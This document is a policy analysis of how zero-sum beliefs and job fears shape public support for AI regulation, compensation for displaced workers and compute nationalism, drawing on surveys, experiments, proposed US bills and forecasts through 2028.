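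Ladreit also found that the story made people more worried about American jobs but not about their own. EUI's *What if you see it?* (2025) describes a later experiment in which Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig surveyed about 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the United States, in 98 occupations directly exposed to generative AI. Some of the workers watched a video of a large language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, these workers were then more supportive of automation taxes and AI regulation, but no more supportive of ordinary redistribution.

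The likely reason is which workers are at risk. TSE's *What if you see it?* (2026) points out that earlier technologies displaced low-skilled and routine workers, while generative AI affects skilled office work. An analyst earning $90,000 a year gets little from existing benefits and pays taxes towards them, so keeping the job is worth far more to them than compensation at normal benefit rates. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of Western Europe, likewise finds less support for redistribution among people in occupations more exposed to AI.

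None of this requires a zero-sum belief about the economy. The analyst may think AI will make the country richer and still want to keep the job. An automation tax both slows the replacement of workers and raises money that a government could pay out to them, so we can't tell from the workers' support which effect they wanted.

Other experiments with information have given mixed results. Golin and Rauh told workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs. Unlike Anelli's videos, this changed the levels of taxation and government benefits they preferred. It also made workers more likely to say they would join a union, but not more willing to retrain or change occupation. The effects came mostly from people who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought.

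Less personal messages have had less effect on people's policy views. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, news about technology's effects on either routine or white-collar work changed support for regulation only modestly. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly changed the policies they wanted.

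Most workers don't yet feel personally threatened by AI. In EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, only 24 percent of over 1,500 American workers surveyed called it a direct threat to their career. But Wilkins reports in *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work* that one in five full-time American workers told the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos that AI had already taken over parts of their job. Workers who watch AI do their tasks every day may react like those who saw Anelli's videos. They may also find that AI takes over the dull parts and leaves them with better work, which a short video can't convey.

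### Data centres as a local case

People can oppose a data centre near their homes without having a view on how AI affects wages. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21 percent supported them and 30 percent were neutral. Nearly two thirds of the opponents felt strongly. By the summer, opposition had grown in both parties.

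Suppose a data centre brings $50 million a year in benefits to 340 million Americans and costs a town of 20,000 people $5 million in noise, water and higher bills. The country gains ten times as much as the town loses, but the average American gains 15 cents while the average resident of the town loses $250. A resident who votes against the data centre may still understand that it is positive-sum.

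A developer could learn why a town objects by offering to pay every resident, say, $300 a year. If residents accepted, they had objected because others were keeping the gains. If they refused, they either saw a harm that money couldn't repair or didn't believe the payments would continue. Communities that have seen other companies break their promises have good reason to doubt that the payments would last.

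Data Center Watch estimates that local opposition has blocked or delayed $64 billion of data centre projects, according to The Verge. That is well under 1 percent of the $10.3 trillion that Brookings expects the buildout to cost by 2032, and some of the delayed projects will go ahead or move elsewhere. Local opposition therefore affects where companies build more than how fast AI develops. The national pause on data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support would be more likely to slow AI, but opposing a local project does not necessarily mean supporting such a pause.

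### Support that needs no zero-sum belief

Many people who expect good things from AI also want more regulation. In the same Annenberg survey, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much. The share who said too little was 83 percent among those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 57 percent among those who expected equally good and bad effects, and 43 percent among those who expected a very positive impact.

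Pessimism can explain only part of this demand for more regulation. Very pessimistic people who wanted more regulation made up about 18 percent of adults (0.83 × 22). Another 20 percent of adults were somewhat pessimistic. Even if all of them wanted more regulation, pessimists would account for only 38 of the 65 points. At least 27 points, or about two fifths of the demand, came from people who did not expect AI to be bad for the country overall.

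Some supporters of regulation resemble the Hopeful Regulators, a group that makes up 23 percent of Californians according to Tech Policy Press' *Mapping California's AI Tribes From Optimists to Alarmed Populists*. Hopeful Regulators are educated, mostly Democratic and enthusiastic about AI, and they want enforceable rules to prevent misuse. Their support for regulation does not by itself make them zero-sum thinkers.

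Fear of losing control of AI is another source of support. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that favours strict limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought serious harm to humanity very likely if companies developed advanced AI without proper safeguards. That question is easy to agree with because it assumes the safeguards are inadequate. A second question is more informative, and a majority answered that AI at the level of human experts should never be built, or should be built only once developers had confirmed that they could control it. Just under one in ten wanted development to follow normal business processes or go as fast as possible.

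*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) links fear of uncontrollable AI to views on current regulation. Its model, which estimates how the probability of one survey answer depends on others, puts the chance of strong concern at 60 percent among people who think current regulation is too lax and 29 percent among those who think it is appropriate. Even among people who considered it too strict, 73 percent supported legal requirements for AI. Because support is so broad, a general question about whether AI needs rules can hardly distinguish between people's motives for supporting them.

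In Britain, the reasons for supporting AI regulation include child safety and copyright. For its *UK AI Compass Report*, Diffusion gave 2,911 adults a series of choices between safety and economic opportunity. On the four choices with the clearest results, three to seven times as many people favored regulation as favored the alternative, while digital identity and the sharing of health data divided them almost evenly. Eighty-five percent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, and 10 percent trusted voluntary guidelines written by the industry. As in the Blue Rose poll, people had to choose between two goals that a sensible policy might combine. Still, wanting to keep chatbots from harming children doesn't imply a belief about who gets rich from AI.

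In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulating it. This suggests that support for regulation depends partly on views about the environment, and not only on zero-sum beliefs about work.

Economic resentment is nevertheless widespread, and it crosses party lines. Diffusion's *California AI Compass* found that 59 percent of Californians, including 55 percent of the state's Republicans, think corporations and a small elite will be the real winners from AI. Barely 20 percent expect working and middle-class families to benefit. These people could want regulation to protect their wages, their children or both, and a poll that measures only support for regulation would not show which.

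Support for slowing AI is just as hard to interpret. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, most Americans said AI was developing too fast. People can want more time to test the systems for safety or to adjust to AI's effects on work without believing that its gains come at anyone's expense.

How quickly AI replaces jobs matters to workers even if AI makes the country richer. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. Suppose AI takes over 10 percent of jobs. Over 20 years, that is 0.5 percent a year, which employers could manage by not replacing some of the people who retire. Over two years, it would be 5 percent a year, twice the rate of retirement, and many people would lose jobs they already had. With the slower change, young people would still miss out on the jobs that nobody refills, but schools and new industries would have much longer to respond. People can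 therefore have good reasons to prefer slower change while understanding that AI's gains are positive-sum.

### The missing test

No published study has tested whether people with a stronger zero-sum mindset are more likely to support regulating AI. Chinoy and colleagues report no results on AI policy, and surveys about AI regulation measure attitudes other than zero-sum beliefs. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, measures whether people see AI as a risk, how predictable they think its consequences are, whether they want regulation, and whether they think their country should cooperate with others even if it loses some sovereignty.

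Results on other issues give a rough idea of what to expect for AI regulation. After Chinoy and colleagues removed the statement closest to each policy from the zero-sum index, moving from 0 to 1 on the index was associated with a rise of 0.07 in support for restricting immigration and up to 0.12 in support for redistribution. If support for regulating AI followed the same pattern, respondents at 0.73 on the index would score only 0.03 to 0.05 higher than those at 0.30, on a policy scale from 0 to 1. A difference that small would be easy to miss in a survey of a thousand people.

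A belief about AI itself would probably predict more, as the results for Substituters suggest. Researchers could check this in the new tracking project by adding the four statements from the American index, which would take a respondent about a minute. The survey would also need separate questions about limits on replacing workers and rules for safety. Otherwise a link with zero-sum belief could be hard to detect, because a large majority wants some kind of regulation for other reasons.

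### Forecast to the end of 2028

There is an 85 percent chance that the last national survey of 2028 to ask Annenberg's question, or a close equivalent, will find that more than half of American adults say the government has done too little to regulate AI.

Support would have to fall by about 15 points to drop below a majority, and it rose in both parties between the spring and summer of 2026. People also have several reasons for their support, so good news on one, such as a recovery in entry-level hiring, would leave the others in place. More workers will probably see AI do parts of their job by 2028, and in Anelli's experiment, seeing this raised support for regulation.

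The federal government is also unlikely to meet the demand for regulation soon. President Trump favours light regulation and stays in office until January 2029. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes how Republican leaders twice failed to get Congress to ban state AI rules, even when their party controlled it. Such a ban has become harder to pass since the midterms, but a strict federal law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

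Even if a majority supported regulating AI in general, a majority might not support protecting jobs from it. Support for job protection would probably be weaker if people expected it to raise prices.

The forecast is most likely to fail if Congress acts and the public decides it has done enough. If a federal law with enforceable rules passed in 2027 and the share of respondents saying "too little" fell below 55 percent within six months, the forecast's probability would drop to about 50 percent.

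## Support for compensating people who lose work

A government could also let AI take over work and compensate the people it hurts. This compensation can be cash, a service such as retraining, or a share in an AI company. In the first section's example, where workers lose 5 and owners gain 15, owners could pay workers 8 and both sides would be better off than before AI. Workers might reject the offer because they are certain to lose the 5 but might never receive the 8.

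### Who should pay and who deserves help

People who think owners gained at the expense of workers' pay will see compensation as returning what was taken, which is a stronger claim than an appeal to generosity. This may be why Americans with zero-sum beliefs are more likely to support redistribution, even when they would have to pay for it. *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) cites an experiment by Jeffrey in which people wanted more redistribution when a discussion of automation raised concerns about fairness.

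The sponsors of one bill to tax AI companies make this argument openly. In a press release from his office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), Democratic congressman Greg Casar promises not to let AI billionaires "get rich by putting you out of work". His co-sponsor Sara Jacobs warns of "the biggest wealth transfer in history". In the example, though, only 5 of the owners' 15 is a transfer from workers, and the other 10 is new output, so repairing the harm justifies a payment of 5. A larger payment needs another reason, and Jacobs gives one when she says that AI companies profit from systems trained on human work.

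Zero-sum beliefs may also narrow the group that people want to help. Suppose a government sets aside $8 billion for a million people who have lost their jobs, 150,000 of whom are not citizens. Each person gets $8,000, or about $9,400 if only citizens qualify. A voter who says that paying non-citizens leaves less for citizens is right, because the budget is fixed. If the budget grows with the number of claimants, citizens get the same amount either way, and AI companies or taxpayers cover the added cost.

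Zero-sum thinkers may want to exclude non-citizens from compensation, but this is inferred from evidence on other issues. They favour tighter limits on immigration, and in Balietti and Marino-Fages's British experiment, prompting people to think in zero-sum terms made them less likely to give to a charity working abroad. Americans tend not to blame workers who lose their jobs to machines, and a non-citizen replaced by software is as blameless as a citizen. But someone who thinks the job belonged to a citizen in the first place may not feel that the non-citizen is owed anything.

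### What frightened workers want

In its 2024 Risks that Matter survey, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked more than 27,000 people in 27 countries whether AI was likely to take over their job within five years. About 35 percent thought so, and the share differed little by education. It was above half in Turkey and South Korea and about a fifth in Austria and Estonia. The table shows estimated support for four policies, with education, income, job security, sex and age held constant.

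| Policy | Think AI is likely to take their job (%) | Think it unlikely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on robots | about 60 | about 47 |
| Basic income | about 55 | about 50 |
| Adult retraining | about 53 | over 60 |
| Higher unemployment benefits | nearly 50 | nearly 50 |

Retraining is the only one of the four policies that frightened workers support less than others do. Its benefits come slowly, and someone who has just seen AI learn to do their job may doubt that the next one will be safer. The tax on robots is the policy they support most relative to other workers. Respondents who thought that many people receive benefits they don't deserve favoured robot taxes and retraining more than other respondents did, and unemployment benefits and basic income less. In countries that already spend heavily on welfare, frightened workers were less keen to expand benefits but just as keen to tax robots.

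These are correlations, and anxious people may differ from others in many ways. Golin and Rauh addressed this problem with an experiment that changed the fears of randomly chosen workers. In spring 2022 they asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation within ten years, and the average answer was about 35 percent. They then told half of the workers the average guess for their own occupation. A worker who had answered 10 percent and was then shown 70 percent saw an estimate 60 points higher than their own.

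Bad news of 50 points or more raised the average income tax rate that workers preferred by 4 percentage points and roughly doubled the basic income they wanted. It did not change their own plans to retrain, but their support for public spending on retraining rose by close to 10 points, even though they were told that other spending would have to fall. This increase was not always statistically significant. Workers who learned that they were in danger therefore seem to have wanted more public retraining without planning to retrain more themselves. They also became 9 points more likely to say they would join a union.

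The tax that respondents wanted on income from work, which they pay themselves, clearly rose, but the effect on the tax they wanted on robots was less clear. This evidence doesn't show that fear makes people want to tax those who gain from AI. Respondents seem to want insurance more than redress.

People can come to support compensation for reasons other than fear. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment in which 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts did three office tasks: improving an email, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The ChatGPT group was no more worried about their own jobs than the others. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial and less likely to want the government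 to limit it. Yet they placed themselves further to the left and were clearly more supportive of government training. There was weaker evidence that they also became more favourable to unemployment benefits and public jobs.

Haslberger and colleagues suggest that the users felt safe but worried about others. If so, these people had something like a positive-sum view, in which AI produces enough to support the people it harms. But the team did not register this explanation before the experiment or measure concern for others. The increase in support for training also came entirely from men.

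*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* seems to contradict both experiments. In Western Europe, people in occupations more exposed to AI want less redistribution and are more likely to support the mainstream right. They tend to expect AI to improve their earnings and job prospects.

Much of the disagreement disappears once exposure to AI is separated from fear of losing work to it. A worker who earns $90,000 might expect AI to raise that by 5 percent, or $4,500, but stand to lose half a year's pay, or $45,000, if AI replaced them. On average, the worker comes out ahead as long as the chance of losing the job is below about 9 percent. A worker who puts the chance at 3 percent has little reason to want higher taxes, while a colleague in the same occupation who puts it at 20 percent has good reason to want insurance. Golin and Rauh led people to see job loss as more likely. Most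 of the Western European workers still think it unlikely, but they could change their minds quickly if layoffs reached their occupations.

The policies also differ. Someone who expects to do well can oppose general redistribution, which would cost them money every year, and still want training for colleagues who do badly. That combination of views would reconcile the Western European results with those of Haslberger and colleagues. In Anelli's experiment, skilled workers who watched AI do their job similarly wanted automation taxes but not an increase in ordinary redistribution.

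*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* finds more support for radical right parties among exposed workers in 26 countries, which is hard to reconcile with the Western European study's finding of less support for the populist right. The two studies measure exposure differently, and the 26-country data come from before ChatGPT, when few workers had a clear idea of how AI could help or harm them.

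### Benefits, retraining and wage insurance

The schemes under discussion in the United States differ in who bears the cost and in what a person must show to receive anything.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who qualifies | Proposals in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Employers, through payroll taxes | People who lose a job after enough time in work | Ron Wyden's bill for longer and broader benefits |
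| Retraining | Taxpayers or AI companies | Displaced workers or current staff | Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund |
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers or an insurance fund | People who move to a lower-paid job | Robert Litan's transition insurance comes closest |
| Basic income | Taxpayers | Everyone | Dividends from a public AI fund come closest |
| Public jobs | AI companies, in the main proposal | People who need work | Casar's Work Protection Administration |
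| Automation tax | Companies that sell or use AI | Nobody directly, since it funds other schemes | Casar's tax on AI companies |
| Public stake in AI companies | Shareholders | The whole public | Bernie Sanders's fund and Donald Trump's voluntary stakes |

Senator Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, introduced in October, would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. The bill would also provide a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the normal system, such as gig workers, and "transition wages" that would give workers displaced by technology up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

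The 8.5 percent trigger suits a recession better than the kind of displacement seen so far. If AI keeps young people out of some careers while they find work in others, national unemployment may hardly rise. Ordinary unemployment insurance also pays nothing to graduates who can't find a first job, because they haven't lost one. The jobseeker's allowance might help them, depending on its rules.

Congress has put more effort into training. Many of the recent bills would set up training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Senator Kelly's bill would make the AI industry pay for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net, according to endorsements collected by the Office of Senator Mark Kelly in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). A bipartisan House bill would give employers a tax credit of 30 percent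 of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A company would have to spend about $8,300 on an employee to get the full credit, and the money would help people who still have a job.

Training is popular with legislators because it offends neither companies nor people who dislike welfare. The OECD results suggest that it appeals less to the people it is meant for. In *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution also said that the Trump administration had cut federal retraining programmes.

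Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would give workers a reason to join. Golin and Rauh's finding that bad news makes workers more willing to join a union suggests there might be some demand for this.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference between a worker's old and new wages. If someone moves from a job at $60,000 to one at $45,000 and the insurance covers half the gap, they receive $7,500 a year. Unemployment benefits do not cover this loss because they stop when a person finds any job. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* offers a costed scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI. Wage insurance was not among the four policies in the OECD comparison, and the public's view of it is hard to guess. Voters could see it as fair cover for bad luck or as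 a subsidy to employers who pay too little.

### Basic income or a guaranteed job

A basic income goes to everyone, so nobody has to prove that AI caused their loss, but each person receives little. A fund of $100 billion a year could give about 270 million American adults $370 each, or 2 million displaced workers $50,000 each.

Americans seem to prefer guaranteed jobs to a basic income. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports a Blue Rose Research survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI did almost all paid work. Most thought jobs gave people dignity and purpose. Younger people and non-voters were more open to a world without paid work, but even among them, fewer than 30 percent welcomed the freedom to pursue their interests instead. When respondents chose between the two policies, more chose the job guarantee overall, though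 middle-aged people were more evenly split and those who had voted for both Joe Biden and Kamala Harris leaned towards basic income.

About half of the OECD's respondents supported a basic income, which does not conflict with the American result. The OECD let respondents support several policies, so they could approve of a basic income and still prefer a job, while Blue Rose made its respondents choose.

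A guaranteed job answers two objections to cash payments. Recipients give something in return, so taxpayers have less reason to think that recipients are living at their expense. The job also restores some of the status people lose with their work, though perhaps not much if everybody knows that a machine could do it better.

Common Dreams reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for "a new jobs guarantee". Casar's bill would create public jobs in house building, infrastructure, child care and elder care through grants to local governments, unions and nonprofits. AI companies would fund it through a tax on either their revenue or the value of the tokens they sell (the small units of data that AI models process), whichever tax was larger. The rates would be 3 percent on revenue and 2 percent on tokens when unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and they would rise with unemployment.

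A 3 percent tax on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $3 billion, enough to fund 50,000 jobs at $60,000 each. A rise of one percentage point in unemployment puts about 1.7 million Americans out of work, and hiring all of them would cost about $100 billion. The programme could therefore cover mass displacement only if AI revenue or the tax rate rose enormously. Its supporters reply that the tax's revenue and job losses would rise together. The computer scientist Serena Booth says in the sponsors' press release that if AI does not replace many workers, the tax will raise little money but the programme will not need much.

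### Taxing automation

An automation tax could pay for any of these schemes, but it raises less money the more it deters companies from replacing workers with machines.

The best economic argument for such a tax is that the current tax system favours machines. According to Osmonbekov, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has argued that it "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". An American employer who pays a worker $60,000 owes another $4,590 in payroll tax. If software can do the same work for $62,000, the employer saves $2,590 by switching, even though the software costs more than the worker's wage. The switch does not make the economy more productive, and the government loses revenue.

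In this case, a 2 percent tax on the software would add $1,240 to its cost, and the employer would still switch. The tax would have to exceed about 4 percent to change the decision. A much higher rate would start to keep employers from adopting software that really is better than the worker, which would also prevent the gains that could fund compensation.

This policy offers both possible remedies to people who see AI as a transfer from workers to owners. That may explain some of its appeal in the OECD survey, but people may also support it simply because they want to keep their jobs.

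### Whether workers can trust the promise

In the example, a worker who accepts AI loses 5 for certain and gains 8 if the compensation arrives. If p is the probability that it does, accepting is worthwhile when

8p − 5 > 0, or p > 0.625

Workers need less trust to accept a more generous promise. An offer of the owners' whole gain of 15 is worth accepting if p, the chance that the promise is kept, is above one third. An offer of 5, which would exactly cover the loss, is worth accepting only if payment is certain. Workers who cannot afford to risk their income would want better odds than these.

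The United States made a similar promise in 1962, when Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance to help people who lost work to imports, mainly with retraining and income support. Congress later added wage top-ups for some older workers. The programme's authority to accept new groups of workers expired in July 2022, although imports continued. Ramamurti, a former White House economic official, says retraining programmes of this type "don't have the best track record of success".

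The programme lasted 60 years, which is long for a government programme, so repeal was not its greatest weakness for an individual worker. If a new programme had a one in 60 chance of ending each year, a worker entitled to 20 years of payments could expect to receive about 84 percent of them. That is well above 62.5 percent, though the estimate is weak because it relies on a single programme.

Qualifying is the larger problem. Applicants for trade assistance had to show that trade contributed to their job loss, and AI's role would often be harder to show. An employer may cut staff because sales are down and then use software to avoid rehiring. With 84 percent of payments likely to survive, a worker would need about a 74 percent chance of qualifying to raise p to 0.625 (0.625/0.84 ≈ 0.74).

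Even ordinary unemployment insurance, which requires no proof that AI caused the job loss, does not reach that figure for the average jobless American. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group for workers, says that most jobless workers are not eligible for benefits. If fewer than half qualify and 84 percent of payments survive, p is below 0.42. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* describes 2026 data in which claims did not rise with unemployment, which researchers attribute partly to differing state rules.

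Someone laid off after ten years of steady work has better odds than that, because that figure also counts jobless people who resigned or have never worked. For that person, p may well exceed 0.625 for a few months of benefits. Full replacement of a lost career is much harder to believe in, as is help for a young person whom nobody hired. The record therefore gives some support to workers who refuse the bargain.

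### A dividend instead of redress

Compensation would require less trust if it were paid before people lost work. A government could give everyone a stake in AI companies now, so that nobody would have to prove what they had lost to receive payments. Such a dividend also lets politicians avoid accusing the companies of taking anything. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that President Trump described the public as potentially "a partner with the companies".

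The stakes in AI companies that Trump has discussed would be voluntary. Fortune (2026) cites industry estimates that they would be 1 to 5 percent, and describes OpenAI's plan for a "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay citizens directly. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) says no details of Trump's talks with the industry had come out by July. Senator Sanders would instead require certain AI companies to give up half their stock. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, the government would also get votes and board seats, and the companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) says Sanders's fund would pay for housing and other public needs as well as dividends.

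The table shows what 340 million Americans would receive from a stake in a single company worth $3 trillion, if the fund paid out 4 percent of its value each year.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $60 billion | $7 |
| 5% | $150 billion | $18 |
| 50% | $1.5 trillion | $176 |

A stake small enough for companies to give away would pay almost nothing, and shareholders would not want to give up one large enough to matter. Paying compensation as a dividend therefore moves the conflict to the day of the transfer, when the public gains what shareholders lose. Paying everyone the same amount does remove the yearly argument over which workers deserve help, but it means that a translator who has lost a $60,000 income gets $176, the same as the owner of the software.

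Alaska shows how dependable such payments can be. The state has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and nobody has to show that oil harmed them. The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 in 2026, according to Fortune, so residents can be nearly certain of receiving something but cannot plan around the amount.

AI shares would be volatile too. The Congressional Research Service reports that a few large technology companies with significant AI activities make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. But the shares have one advantage as insurance, because if AI companies profit by replacing workers, dividends will be highest when the most people need them. If AI disappoints, fewer people will have lost their jobs. The shares would not provide this insurance if competition held profits down while AI kept replacing people,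 because customers would receive the gains through lower prices and the fund would have little to distribute.

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) observes that public ownership also gives the government a financial reason to help the companies grow. Voters who receive dividends might come to share that interest and become more reluctant to support rules that cut profits. A few dollars a year is unlikely to have that effect on someone who still fears losing a job.

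In the Blue Rose poll that Ramamurti describes, the most popular answer to who should own robots and AI systems was that every citizen should own an equal share. Trump voters were somewhat more likely than Democrats to choose private ownership, but they also preferred broad sharing. Respondents were imagining a world with almost no paid work, so the result may not carry over to a tax on today's companies. This answer also limits ownership to citizens. A foreign resident who loses a job to AI might have a claim to compensation but not to a citizen's dividend, so an ownership scheme could appeal to zero-sum thinkers partly because it excludes non-citizens.

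Researchers could test how much the label matters by offering everyone the same $1,000 payment, funded the same way, and describing it to half of them as a dividend and to the other half as compensation for lost jobs. If the dividend label raised support mainly among people with low scores on the zero-sum index, it would be appealing to those who dislike blaming companies. If it raised support among high scorers, it might be weakening their belief that one side's gain is the other's loss.

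### Forecast to the end of 2028

There is a 10 percent chance that by the end of 2028 the United States will enact a federal law giving cash, wage insurance or public jobs specifically to workers displaced by AI or other automation. Retraining grants, studies, universal dividends and general extensions of unemployment benefits would not count.

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll that Blake cites, nearly 80 percent of Americans said that protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. But Americans disagree about how to protect them, and the people most afraid of AI are not especially keen on the training programmes that Congress finds easiest to pass.

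In August, before the Democrats' midterm victory, Semafor reported that House Democrats were eager to act on AI if they won the chamber. They will have to reintroduce their bills, find Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and get the president's signature. Trump has shown more interest in voluntary stakes than in new taxes on AI companies. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would only track layoffs, improve forecasts and study retraining. If a recession came, Congress would probably extend ordinary benefits, which is quicker than setting up a programme where officials have to determine who lost their job to AI.

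If at least five Republican senators co-sponsored a bill that met the forecast's terms before the end of 2027, the probability would rise to about 30 percent.

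## Support for keeping AI computing power at home

Arguments over regulation and compensation are usually about conflict between workers and owners in the same country. People can also see AI as a contest between countries, often over compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI). Policies of compute nationalism treat compute as a national possession that a country should build at home and keep from its rivals. No published study has compared zero-sum belief with support for such policies, so the link has to be inferred from experiments on trade and from polls about China and AI.

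### Export controls, data centres and sovereign AI

US policy on selling AI chips to China has changed direction several times. The table combines a timeline from ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) with the 2025 reversal that Becher (2025) describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The last row shows a newer rule.

| Date | US policy on AI chips for China |
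|---|---|
| 2022 | The Biden administration requires export licences for certain advanced chips |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts exports |
| July 2025 | It lets Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to meet US limits |
| December 2025 | It agrees to sales of the H200 to approved customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
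| November 2026 | The department requires licences for renting out restricted chips abroad |

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that before November, a Chinese company that could not legally buy the best Nvidia chips could still rent time on them abroad. A new US rule counts remote access as an export. Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off affected customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The article also reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips had reached China despite the controls.

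Supporters of the controls make a military argument. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, expects the side with the better AI model to have a decisive advantage in future wars, so he wants to keep American chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud services and models from China. He adds that a larger lead would let the United States regulate AI at home without giving China the advantage. Others would rather sell China the chips so that American companies lead the market there.

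Compute seems to limit Chinese developers. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that they were short of it because of both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026. Given this gap, Chinese companies would probably have less compute than American ones even if the United States sold them anything they could afford.

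The Trump administration wants companies to build data centres in the United States quickly and with few rules. Lissner describes its aims as preserving America's lead and spreading American chips, software and cloud services around the world. The economic case for building data centres is growth, although about three quarters of the extra spending on them has so far gone on imports. Data centres often receive generous public incentives, and residents told Lissner they got few permanent jobs in return.

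The European Union's main worry is dependence on the United States. About 80 percent of its digital infrastructure and technology comes from outside the bloc, according to Trindade Pereira's *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* (2026). In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a package of laws to strengthen European suppliers of chips, cloud services and AI. Its strictest tier would in effect bar non-European companies from public contracts in sectors such as defence and healthcare. The Commission also plans seven large AI computing centres, or "gigafactories", for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

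Supporters of the package fear a "kill switch", a foreign government's ability to cut off services that European hospitals or armies rely on. The risk proved real soon after the Commission published its proposals, when the Trump administration cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, even for the company's own foreign employees. Access returned on 1 July.

The security case for the gigafactories is like the case for insurance. If the computers last five years, €30 billion comes to €6 billion a year before running costs. If losing access to foreign AI would cost Europe €120 billion and the gigafactories would prevent the whole loss, they would be worth building as long as the chance of a cut-off was above 5 percent a year. People can accept this reasoning without believing that America gains when Europe loses. The protection would be incomplete, though, because centres filled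 with American chips would keep running after a cut-off but could not easily expand.

### What trade experiments suggest

Suppose a sale of chips makes the United States 4 units richer and China 10 units richer. A person who thinks trade is always zero-sum will assume that America loses what China gains, and would say the same about a sale of soybeans. Another person may accept both figures but care about relative gains, and dislike the sale because China gains 6 units more than the United States. A third may expect China to spend its gain on weapons that reduce American security by more than 4 units. This third person holds a zero-sum belief about chips, possibly a correct one, but could still support selling soybeans to China.

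The best evidence on how common such motives are comes from *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2017). Mutz and Kim surveyed Americans in October 2013, then described an invented trade policy to 2,350 of them that December. Some read that the policy would create jobs in both the United States and its trading partner. Others read that the United States would gain jobs while its partner lost them, or the reverse.

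Respondents cared a great deal about American jobs. Average support was 69 percent higher when the United States gained, and only 22 percent favoured a policy that would cost one American job and create 1,000 abroad. What happened to the trading partner made no clear difference on average. When Americans gained, support was 2.78 in one version and 2.74 in the other on a four-point scale, a gap that could easily be chance.

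Half of the respondents had said in the earlier survey that trade helps employment in one country and hurts it in the other. They liked the policy better when the partner country lost jobs than when both countries gained them. Since average support among all respondents was almost equal in the two cases, the other half must have leaned towards mutual gain.

Nearly everyone in the zero-sum half thought the United States was losing from trade, so some may have wanted to correct that imbalance rather than hurt a partner for its own sake. Respondents also tended to think Americans gained more when the partner lost, even though the stated American gain was the same. Part of the apparent wish to see others lose may therefore come from misjudging how much one's own country gains.

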